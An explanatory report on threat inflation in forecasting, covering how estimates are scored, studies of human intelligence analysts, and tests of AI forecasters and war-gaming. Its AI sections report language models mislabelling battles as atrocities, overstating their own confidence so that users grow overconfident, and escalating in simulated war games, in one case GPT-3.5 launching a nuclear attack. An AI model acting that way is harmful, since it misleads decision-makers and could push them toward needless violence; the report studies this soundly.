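Suppose an analyst gives each of ten threats a 40% chance, and two of them occur. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36, for each threat that occurred and 0.4², or 0.16, for each of the eight that did not. These add up to 2.00, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.20. The signed bias is 40% minus 20%, or +20 points. If the analyst had said 20% each time, the Brier score would have been 0.16 and the signed bias zero.

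| Forecasts for ten threats, of which two occur | Brier score | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for all ten | 0.20 | +20 points |
| 20% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0% for all ten | 0.20 | −20 points |
| 80% for the two that occur, 5% for the other eight | 0.01 | 0 |

An analyst who dismisses all ten threats gets the same Brier score as one who doubles their number. An agency that tracked only Brier scores could therefore go from dismissing threats to overstating them without noticing.

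Ten forecasts are too few to show that anyone inflates threats, however. If each threat had a 40% chance of occurring, independent of the others, two or fewer of the ten would still occur about one time in six. With a hundred such threats, twenty or fewer would almost never occur.

The analyst who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives a minister no help in deciding which threats to prepare for. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, compare such an analyst to a weather forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every tenth day. What both lack is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that separates the two skills:

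Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty here is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the example. Anyone who knows only the overall rate will get that score. The analyst who said 40% adds 0.04 for miscalibration. The analyst in the last row of the table completely separates the real threats from the others, which removes the 0.16, but adds 0.01 because the forecasts should have been 100% and 0%.

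Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would correct the calibration of the analyst who said 40% but worsen that of the analyst who said 20%. It would not help either analyst distinguish one threat from another.

### Scoring estimates of quantities

Probabilities of events are easier to score than quantities. Abbot Smith, a CIA official who worked on the national estimates, described the difficulty of scoring quantities in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). If an estimate says the Soviets have 500 missiles and they turn out to have 510, most people would call it right, but it is unclear how many more missiles would make it wrong.

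Analysts can estimate a figure by giving a range and saying how confident they are that it contains the true figure. Interval coverage is the share of such ranges that do. As Kelly and Mandel explain in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), 90% of the ranges that someone gives with 90% confidence should contain the true figure. If only 60% do, the ranges are too narrow and the analyst is overconfident. If all of them do, the ranges are probably too wide, as when an analyst says that an adversary has between zero and a million missiles.

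Coverage also doesn't show whether an estimate was too high or too low, so a study of inflation should record on which side of the range the truth fell. The American range for Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 was far too high, while the range forecast in 1964 was far too low. A long run of misses on one side suggests a bias, but less strongly than it may appear if the errors are not independent. Warhead forecasts were too high for eight years from 1978, but each year's estimators probably inherited assumptions from the year before.

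### What officials answered in a survey

National security officials were badly overconfident in the largest public test of their judgement. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States between 2015 and 2023, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few thousand judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

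When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about everything.

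All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, and it made little difference whether the officials were civilian or military, American or foreign. Professional experience did not seem to help much either. Friedman found that 775 people recruited online to take the same survey were roughly as overconfident as one class at the US National War College.

Overconfidence differs from threat inflation because it can also lead officials to understate threats. Of the statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true, 32% were true. If they judge attacks the same way, their 90% forecasts are much too high and their 10% forecasts are too low. These errors can cancel out in the signed bias. Suppose an analyst gives 90% to fifty threats, of which thirty occur, and 10% to fifty others, of which twenty occur. The average forecast and the share of threats that occur are both 50%, so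 the signed bias is zero, although the forecasts in each group were 30 points off.

The officials in Friedman's survey were off by 33 points when they gave a 90% chance but by only 22 points when they gave a 10% chance. This suggested that they were more ready to believe false statements than to reject true ones, but the survey might also have contained too many plausible falsehoods. Friedman therefore ran an experiment in which half of the officials received a question and the other half received its reverse. For example, one group estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. If people judge both versions consistently, the two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

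This is a bias in favour of whatever the question proposes, perhaps because it is easier to think of reasons for something than reasons against it. Friedman suggests that it contributes to threat inflation, which is plausible because people who worry about an adversary tend to ask whether it will attack, not whether it will refrain from attacking. Similarly, an analyst who asks whether Iraq's aluminium tubes are for centrifuges is prone to answer yes, while one who asks what the tubes are for has to divide the probability among centrifuges, rockets and any other uses.

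The effect is modest, however, since a total of 110% means an average excess of about five points per question. When the question is about a reassuring outcome, such as "will the ceasefire hold?", the same effect leads officials to underestimate the threat. Friedman's experiment therefore shows that wording can change an estimate when the evidence stays the same, but not that officials overestimate threats in particular. A tester can run the same check on a language model by asking it the question both ways.

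In a further experiment, Friedman gave 689 officials a short text before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The text described how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials who received the text spent an average of two minutes reading it, and their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. This is a real improvement, but they would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to lower certainty.

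Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course on calibration. The analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the statements. Afterward, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. Improvement on one task did not go with improvement on the other, which is hard to explain if the course had taught them to judge their own knowledge. It seems to have made them less confident in general, whether or not they had been overconfident.

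### What analysts wrote in Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that analysts had made in the course of their work, and got nearly the opposite result. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit made the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, they gave each forecast a number from 0 to 10. One analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the division then determined what had happened.

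The 1,514 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%, and their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened. When they erred, they were usually too cautious, giving 75% to events that should have been given about 90%, and 25% to events that should have been given about 10%.

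This record is good evidence that intelligence analysts can be accurate, but weaker evidence that they do not inflate threats. The events included good, bad and neutral news, and the study does not report separately whether analysts overestimated or underestimated threats. An agency could overestimate the likelihood of both attacks and peace agreements, underestimate the likelihood of uneventful outcomes, and still show no bias on average.

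Underconfidence can also inflate unlikely threats. Reporting a 10% chance of war as 25% is underconfident because it moves the forecast closer to 50%, but a minister who reads it will worry more than the evidence warrants. Most wars that analysts write about are unlikely in any given six months. Habitual hedging may therefore raise estimates of the gravest threats, while lowering estimates of attacks that are coming.

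Mandel and Barnes showed that an agency could correct much of this hedging by making the forecasts more extreme afterward. On the scale the analysts used, the correction turned 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%, and cut the average calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. But it also turned 10% into 0%, and telling a government that there is no chance of a war is reckless. The Brier score does little to discourage this. Moving a hundred forecasts of war from 10% to 0% improves the score even if one of the hundred wars breaks out. The logarithmic score, an alternative that Friedman and Zeckhauser describe, takes the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to what happened, so if a single war forecast at 0% broke out, the penalty would be infinite. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

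A later Canadian study by the same pair, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), also found accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found the same pattern whether or not analysts had attached numbers. It also found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers decide for themselves what the words mean. All of this research concerns forecasts made by or for one government, and some of it reuses the same data, so it is closer to one long study than to several independent confirmations.

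### Why the results differ

The gap between Brier scores of 0.280 and 0.074 exaggerates the difference in skill, because some questions are harder than others. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 when predicting fair coin tosses, while someone who gives the right odds of drawing an ace will score about 0.07. A fairer test compares each group with someone who knows nothing about individual questions, and the results still disagree on that test. The Canadian analysts did far better than the 0.240 a person would have scored by giving every forecast the average rate, while Friedman's officials did worse than a person who answered 50% throughout.

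One obvious difference is that Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, while the Canadian forecasts went through a manager and often through colleagues and other experts. Friedman says that the survey measures intuitions, not real-world judgements. The Canadians were also specialists writing about their own region, whereas a career logistics officer has no particular reason to know whether Boko Haram has killed more people than ISIS.

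Review alone does not explain good calibration, though, because other reviewed work has done worse. Friedman cites a study which found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American national estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study Friedman cites found that 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts were poorly calibrated overall, with overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

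*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports a better result for ten published products. Readers inferred a probability from the wording of each forecast, and experts who had not seen the forecasts judged the outcomes. Of the 34 events with an inferred probability of about 80%, 28 happened. But the study covered only 144 forecasts, and eight of the ten products came from commercial publishers.

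Easy questions may also explain why the Canadians were underconfident, since people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Smith thought that most judgements in the American estimates were probably correct but too easy to be worth counting. Counting them would be like measuring a major league baseball team's batting average against amateurs.

The Canadian data go against this explanation. The analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that experts rated as harder, whereas the usual pattern is less underconfidence or none. The 2017 study also found that forecasts among the key judgements, which are presumably not trivial, were as good as the rest. But both comparisons include only questions that the analysts chose to answer. An analyst can leave an impossible question out of a report or cover it with "might", while an official taking a survey has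 to give a number. This freedom, more than the difficulty of any one question, may make the Canadian analysts look better than they are.

Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as the explanation for the caution. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, while Friedman's officials risked only disappointing feedback. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers, which supports this explanation. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013) had examined 1,422 forecasts from memoranda and interdepartmental committee reports. Kelly and Mandel also cite it as evidence that underconfidence is greatest where analysts are most accountable.

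Kelly and Mandel's own experiment suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Their analysts had no manager to satisfy, so the researchers expected overconfidence on both tasks. The analysts were overconfident when giving ranges but underconfident on the true-or-false statements. They may have carried a professional habit of caution into the test, but it did not prevent overconfidence on the ranges. The form of the question matters, and possibly how easy it is, since the analysts got about 80% of the first set of statements right.

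No experiment has varied review, subject knowledge, choice of question and accountability separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Most likely, specialists can forecast very well when they choose the questions and consider them carefully, but quick answers to other people's questions are often bad. Both happen in government, where a carefully hedged estimate may reach an official who, like those in Friedman's survey, is wrong more than a quarter of the time when completely certain.

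### Estimates that nobody can score

These studies could score only some of the judgements that intelligence analysts make. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements. They excluded the quarter that explained why something had happened and another 15% that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". They also excluded forecasts worded too vaguely to convert into a number and forecasts whose outcomes remained unclear. That left 1,514, or 39% of the total. In the 2017 study, 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts could not be coded.

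Mandel and Barnes checked whether excluding vague forecasts had made their analysts look more accurate than they were. When they treated those forecasts as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. This suggests that the exclusions had little effect on average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the vague forecasts overstated threats, because the researchers assigned the 50% themselves. If readers had taken most of those "coulds" and "mights" as warnings, the analysts could have been spreading alarm without any effect on their scores.

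Even when an estimate clearly calls something likely or unlikely, it can be unclear later whether that thing happened. One of the American estimates that Lehner and colleagues scored judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers took this to mean a probability of about 79% that outside actors would not be a major driver. Asked later what had happened, one expert said the forecast was definitely false, and another could not answer. Smith noted in 1969 that an estimate of how an adversary would respond to an American action cannot be checked if the United States never takes that action.

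The most serious gap in these large studies is that they offer the least direct evidence about claims of hidden weapons, the kind of judgement that went most badly wrong in 2002. "Iraq has chemical weapons" would fall outside the Canadian study because it is not a forecast. Friedman did score claims about present facts, but only where the answers were available.

When the truth about a secret arsenal comes out, it often comes from inspectors or an invading army, and governments send those mainly where they already suspect something. These missions uncover the cases where suspicion was excessive, such as Iraq in 2003, while programmes in countries that nobody suspected may stay hidden for decades. A collection of resolved cases could therefore contain too many overestimates, even if an agency misses real arsenals as often as it reports ones that don't exist.

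Warnings can also change what they predict. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates that each of ten possible attacks has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing. The government acts on the warnings and prevents half of the attacks that would have happened. On average, only three will then take place. Although the analyst made no mistake, they will have a signed bias of +30 points and a Brier score of 0.30, worse than someone who said 50% every time. Smith wondered how anyone should mark such an estimate, and Lehner and colleagues list this problem among the objections they hear most often from analysts.

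Lehner and colleagues reply that scorers can get some outcomes wrong as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This is a good answer when scorers are honestly confused about what happened in Iraq, but not when the predicted event was prevented, because prevention always makes warnings look too high. Scoring more forecasts will not remove that bias. It probably matters less in the Canadian record than it would in an American one, since Canada can seldom stop a war in the Middle East.

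An agency cannot excuse every false alarm by saying that its warning prevented the threat, or no warning could ever count as inflated. The clearest evidence comes from warnings that nobody acted on, since that excuse does not apply to them. Those warnings may not be typical, because governments presumably ignore the ones they find least convincing.

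## Do AI models overestimate threats when their forecasts are tested?

The best AI forecasting systems now predict public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. This doesn't show whether they overestimate threats, because the leading contests score how far a forecast was from the outcome, not whether it was too high or too low. The few studies that do show this found false alarms in some places and missed escalations in others, mostly in small or older models.

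### General forecasting skill

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of conflict events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the market questions,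 Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered once and largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. The institute concedes that it has to account for the two-year gap with a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

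A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pits professional forecasters against bots every season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bot team by about 20 points a question. In spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, the professionals led the ten best bots by 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer. The p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Good Judgment cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus as evidence against parity, which was fair in early 2025 but is now out of date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) drops an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best people, though de Neufville now works with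 an AI forecasting company.

Only the best systems are this good, and an agency that buys an ordinary chatbot is not getting one of them. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points per question worse than the professionals.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that the AI models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, partly answers this objection by pointing out that the superforecasters saw the price too. One of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did slightly better than the price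 they were shown, but neither result is conclusive given that Dominus tested 527 forecasters. Of those, 442 did reliably worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged.

Whether models copy market prices matters more for intelligence work than for comparing people with machines. ForecastBench tests its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They lack the search tools of the leading systems, so their results are weak evidence about Cassi. But the difference shows how much of a respectable score can come from other people's judgement, and an analyst who asks a model about a secret missile programme will seldom have a market price to give it.

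### Which countries will see more violence?

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict if violence would escalate in 22 countries. Escalation meant that deaths from armed conflict over 30 days exceeded the recent level by more than 30%. The prompt gave only the country's name and the dates. The test had 30 cases for each country, and violence escalated in 132 of the 660 cases (20%). Escalation is uncommon even in countries at war. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), which applies the same threshold over two weeks, reports it in 21% of 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine.

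Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event or protest, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. For the four with the most coverage, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred.

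Llama and GPT-4o each overpredicted escalation in some countries and missed it in others. Llama predicted escalation in Myanmar every month for two and a half years, but it occurred in only three of those months. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 Ukrainian cases, of which three were correct, but in none of the Lebanese cases, where violence escalated eight times. GPT-4o predicted escalation every month in Mali, but it gave no warning about Iran or Israel and never predicted escalation in Ethiopia, where it missed eleven escalations.

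Nemkova also tested a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, on the same task. It used eleven measurements of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether deaths had risen in the past two weeks, and no country names. On F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of escalations caught, the regression scored 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. In the least-covered countries it only tied with Llama, because raising the alarm every time earns a fairly good F1 score where escalation is more common.

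F1 conceals how often each forecaster raised the alarm, but Nemkova's other figures make it possible to work this out:

| Forecaster | Escalations predicted | Correct | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country and dates only | 456 | 110 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 273 | 68 | 64 |
| Llama, with recent event counts | 201 | 42 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 154 | 24 | 108 |
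| Regression | 256 | 78 | 54 |

All five forecasters warned of more escalations than the 132 that occurred, and Llama warned of more than three times as many. But the regression also warned of nearly twice as many, in part because Nemkova fitted it to give escalations and quiet periods equal weight. Someone who wants to catch most escalations may reasonably answer "yes" at a probability of 30%, so a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the forecaster overestimated the probability or set a low threshold for warning.

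The rows with event counts come from a second test, in which Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months. The models then raised far fewer alarms, and GPT-4o's total came close to the true number of escalations. But its warnings became less accurate. Only 16% were correct, compared with the 20% expected from picking cases at random. An auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that the event counts had nearly eliminated GPT-4o's threat inflation, and would have missed that they left it unable to distinguish months with escalations from months without them.

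Nemkova concludes that language models put countries into categories and do not forecast, which is more than the first test can show. A country's name and a date contain almost no information about whether next month will be worse than this one, so even a perfect forecaster would have had to give much the same answer for a country every time. Since violence escalated in fewer than half the cases in every country, the sensible answer was always "no". By that standard, GPT-4o's 120 "no" answers were reasonable, despite its five misses, while Llama's 210 predictions of escalation were not. The second test is better evidence for Nemkova's conclusion, but it gave the models only three monthly totals, much less data than the regression used.

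The news coverage explanation is also uncertain. Llama may have learned to associate neglected countries with war because little else about them appears in English, but Nemkova could not inspect the training data. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 cases from Israel, the most heavily covered country, and was right in only one. Unlike current systems, neither model could search for news or reason before answering, so the results are a poor guide to how often a 2026 system would raise a false alarm.

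### Forecasts during the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested newer models and gave them much more information. They chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the day before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to an Iranian apology to its neighbours. At each one, they gave five models up to 120,000 tokens of news, roughly the length of a long novel, and asked for an analysis and a probability. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their training had ended before the war began, so they could not recall what happened.

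On the 42 questions with checkable answers, the models' average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.50. They did best on economic consequences, such as gas prices after Qatar stopped production (0.79), and worst on political signals and on whether the war would draw in other countries (both 0.67). The score is one minus the average gap between probability and outcome. Unlike with the Brier score, forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70.

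The score also hides the direction of the errors, but the published results for each question, read together with the models' answers, reveal it in several important cases:

| Question | Average probability | Outcome by mid-March |
|---|---|---|
| Will the United States strike Iran? (asked the day before) | 81% | Yes |
| Could it put sanctions or diplomacy before military action? (asked the day before) | 52% | No |
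| Will Britain become directly involved? | 35% | No |
| Will Iran withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? | 82% | No |
| Could nuclear weapons be used? | 9% | No |

The models greatly overestimated the chance that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments. Gemini's forecast for withdrawal was 95%, on the reasoning that a government fighting for its survival would see the treaty as a liability. Its forecast for British involvement was 65%, apparently because it gave too much weight to opposition politicians who were demanding it. Claude's was 18%, and it cited Britain's absence from the first strikes. A single war without the use of nuclear weapons is compatible with the 9% forecast for their use, though that figure may look high.

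GPT-5.4 also erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating diplomacy. After mediators reported progress in talks, it gave a 60% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first, but it also gave a 75% chance of strikes. A government can negotiate and bomb in turn, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. They resemble the bias that Friedman found in national security officials, who tended to favour whatever the question proposed. If the models share this bias, whether they look alarmist or complacent will depend on whether users ask about attacks or peace.

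Li and colleagues also asked the models at every stage how the war would end. Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4 rated a narrow nuclear agreement mediated by Oman as the most likely outcome. As the fighting spread, the models shifted towards predicting a war of attrition that would end, if at all, in an untidy, unwritten ceasefire. None ever predicted a world war in the sense of direct fighting between the major powers. In this case, at least, the models first underestimated the conflict and revised their forecasts only after events had proved them wrong. The study ended on 18 March, too early to check most of the timetables in their later forecasts.

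Some of the models' accuracy may come from later news that got into the prompts. Li and colleagues meant each prompt to contain only news from before the moment in question. But when they asked, as of 28 February, whether Iran would retaliate, Claude answered 95% and cited Iranian missile strikes on American bases that news outlets had already reported. It also named the new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. This may have happened because news sites often update an article without changing its date. Most of the questions also asked about some form of escalation, and a great deal of escalation occurred in the fortnight they covered. A model that habitually predicted the worst would have scored well in that fortnight but badly in a crisis that de-escalated.

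### Mislabelling violence in West Africa

Threat inflation can start before anyone makes a forecast, when a system classifies reports of past events. Muki and Owolabi (2026) had small language models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, and compared the answers with labels from ACLED, a widely used database of political violence. To measure the direction of the models' errors, they took the share of battles that a model labelled as attacks on civilians and subtracted the share of attacks on civilians that it labelled as battles. A positive result means the model was more likely to mistake fighting between armed groups for atrocities against civilians than the reverse.

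In Cameroon, all four general-purpose models mistook battles for attacks on civilians at a higher rate than they made the opposite error. Google's Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles as attacks on civilians and none of 362 real attacks as battles, a difference of +18 percentage points. The difference was +10 for Llama and between +2 and +3 for Mistral and Olmo. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on about 81,000 labelled African events made almost no errors of either kind.

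An analyst who received Gemma's labels would think worse of the armed groups than the reports justified, and might misjudge their intentions. Loaded wording made such errors more likely. Adding "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed the label in 21% of trials, while neutral additions changed it in about 4%.

Muki and Owolabi also report that every model was less likely to label the actions of government forces as attacks on civilians than those of other armed groups, by 18 to 36 percentage points in Nigeria. Most of this gap probably reflects real differences between the events, because one of their specially trained models had a gap of 31 points even though it classified 97% of the Nigerian events correctly. Stronger evidence of bias comes from Mistral, which was 22 points less likely to recognise a real attack on civilians in Nigeria if government forces were responsible.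 The same model can therefore understate a state's brutality while overstating a rebel group's.

These models are tiny by current standards, with three to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An agency might still use a model that size to sort large volumes of reports cheaply on its own computers.

### Overconfidence and optimism

Much of the research on bias in language models concerns confidence, which is different from overestimating threats. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate how likely their answers were to be right. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (OpenAI's o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). People who took the same test answered 66% correctly and expected to get 70%.

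In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. Accuracy rose by about six or seven percentage points. Overconfidence also rose, by four points when people saw only the model's answer and by nearly eight when they also saw its confidence level. Answers the model gave with relatively low confidence did not make people more accurate, but still made them more confident. An analyst using a model could likewise get a better estimate but become more confident in it than the improvement justifies.

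Newer models can overestimate or underestimate their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when models hand decisions to a person, found that Llama 4 Maverick and three other models overestimated their accuracy in most conditions, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 mostly underestimated theirs. Larger models in the same family could err in either direction.

These findings don't show that models inflate threats, because overconfidence makes low estimates too low as well as high ones too high, as it did for the officials Friedman studied.

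*OptimismBench* (2026) comes closer, because it measures whether models lean towards good or bad outcomes. Of 16 models from eight developers, 14 were too optimistic and two, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, were too pessimistic. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, and returned when the models had to work it out, as they would in an intelligence estimate. The subject of the scenario made little difference. If the same biases carry over to questions about war, most models would understate threats and Anthropic's would overstate them, so an agency that changed suppliers could reverse its bias without intending to. But nobody has shown that they do carry over, and in the Iran study Claude Sonnet's forecasts were not consistently the most alarming. It gave the highest probability of strikes, but the lowest probabilities of a break with non-proliferation and of nuclear use.

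No published study appears to have measured whether the newest models overestimate or underestimate the probability of conflict on average, and by how much. A researcher could do this fairly easily with ForecastBench, which publishes its forecasts and takes some of its questions from ACLED. The test would compare the average probability each system gave to rising violence with how often violence rose. It would cover only violence that journalists and monitors can see, and the data would need to include enough quiet periods as well as crises.

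No one seems to have tested any AI model, new or old, on estimates of capability, such as how many missiles an adversary has or how soon it could build a nuclear weapon. The studies of conflict all concern events that became public within weeks, and the size of an arsenal seldom becomes public that quickly. We can't safely infer bias in capability estimates from those studies, because a model could judge the chance of an attack well and still be badly wrong about the attacker's strength, as American agencies were with Russia in 2022.

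## Do AI models favour escalation, and does that inflate threats?

Most research on language models and war measures how forcefully a model responds to a crisis, not how dangerous it rates the adversary. Suppose two models are given the same reports of troops gathering on a disputed border, and both put the chance of an invasion at 10%. One recommends sending reinforcements to deter it, and the other recommends talks because reinforcements might provoke it. If the evidence supports 10%, neither has inflated the threat. A third model might inflate it, putting the chance at 60%, and still recommend giving up the disputed territory because its own side would lose the war.

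### The 2024 war games

The worry that AI models favour escalation comes largely from one experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran war games among eight imaginary countries, all played by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without preference training. They ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

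The researchers scored each action, giving −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated early, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base did so in about 7%.

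The scoring makes the models look more consistently prone to escalation than they were. A country that opened peace talks and made one show of force on the same day scored +2, which counts as escalation. Some of the imaginary countries also had instructions to change the world order, so even the neutral scenario contained a source of conflict. No people played the same game for comparison, although Rivera and colleagues cite earlier war games in which people were more cautious.

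The experiment did not measure whether the models overestimated their rivals. In one game GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, described a neighbour's new nuclear weapons as a significant threat and then launched a full nuclear attack on it. That description may well have been accurate, even though the response was reckless.

### Advice that varies with the model, the country and the prompt

Later work found that models differ greatly in how readily they recommend force. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 short scenarios for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They inserted the names of real countries to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions, which they put to seven models. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation much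 more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results also depended on which answers were available: Gemini 1.5 often chose force when the only alternative was to refrain from it, but usually chose to threaten force when that was an option.

The models also gave different advice to different countries. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the seven recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India. The questions were about what each country should do, not what it would do, so the answers don't show that models underestimate Chinese and Russian aggression. A model might advise Russia to hold back because it predicts that Russia would lose, or because its training discourages it from helping Russia to attack anyone. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary of the results,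 attributes the pattern to training data, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

A user can also change a model's appetite for force quite easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral war game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried several remedies:

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
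| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 8% lower |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks before acting | 4.61 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 |

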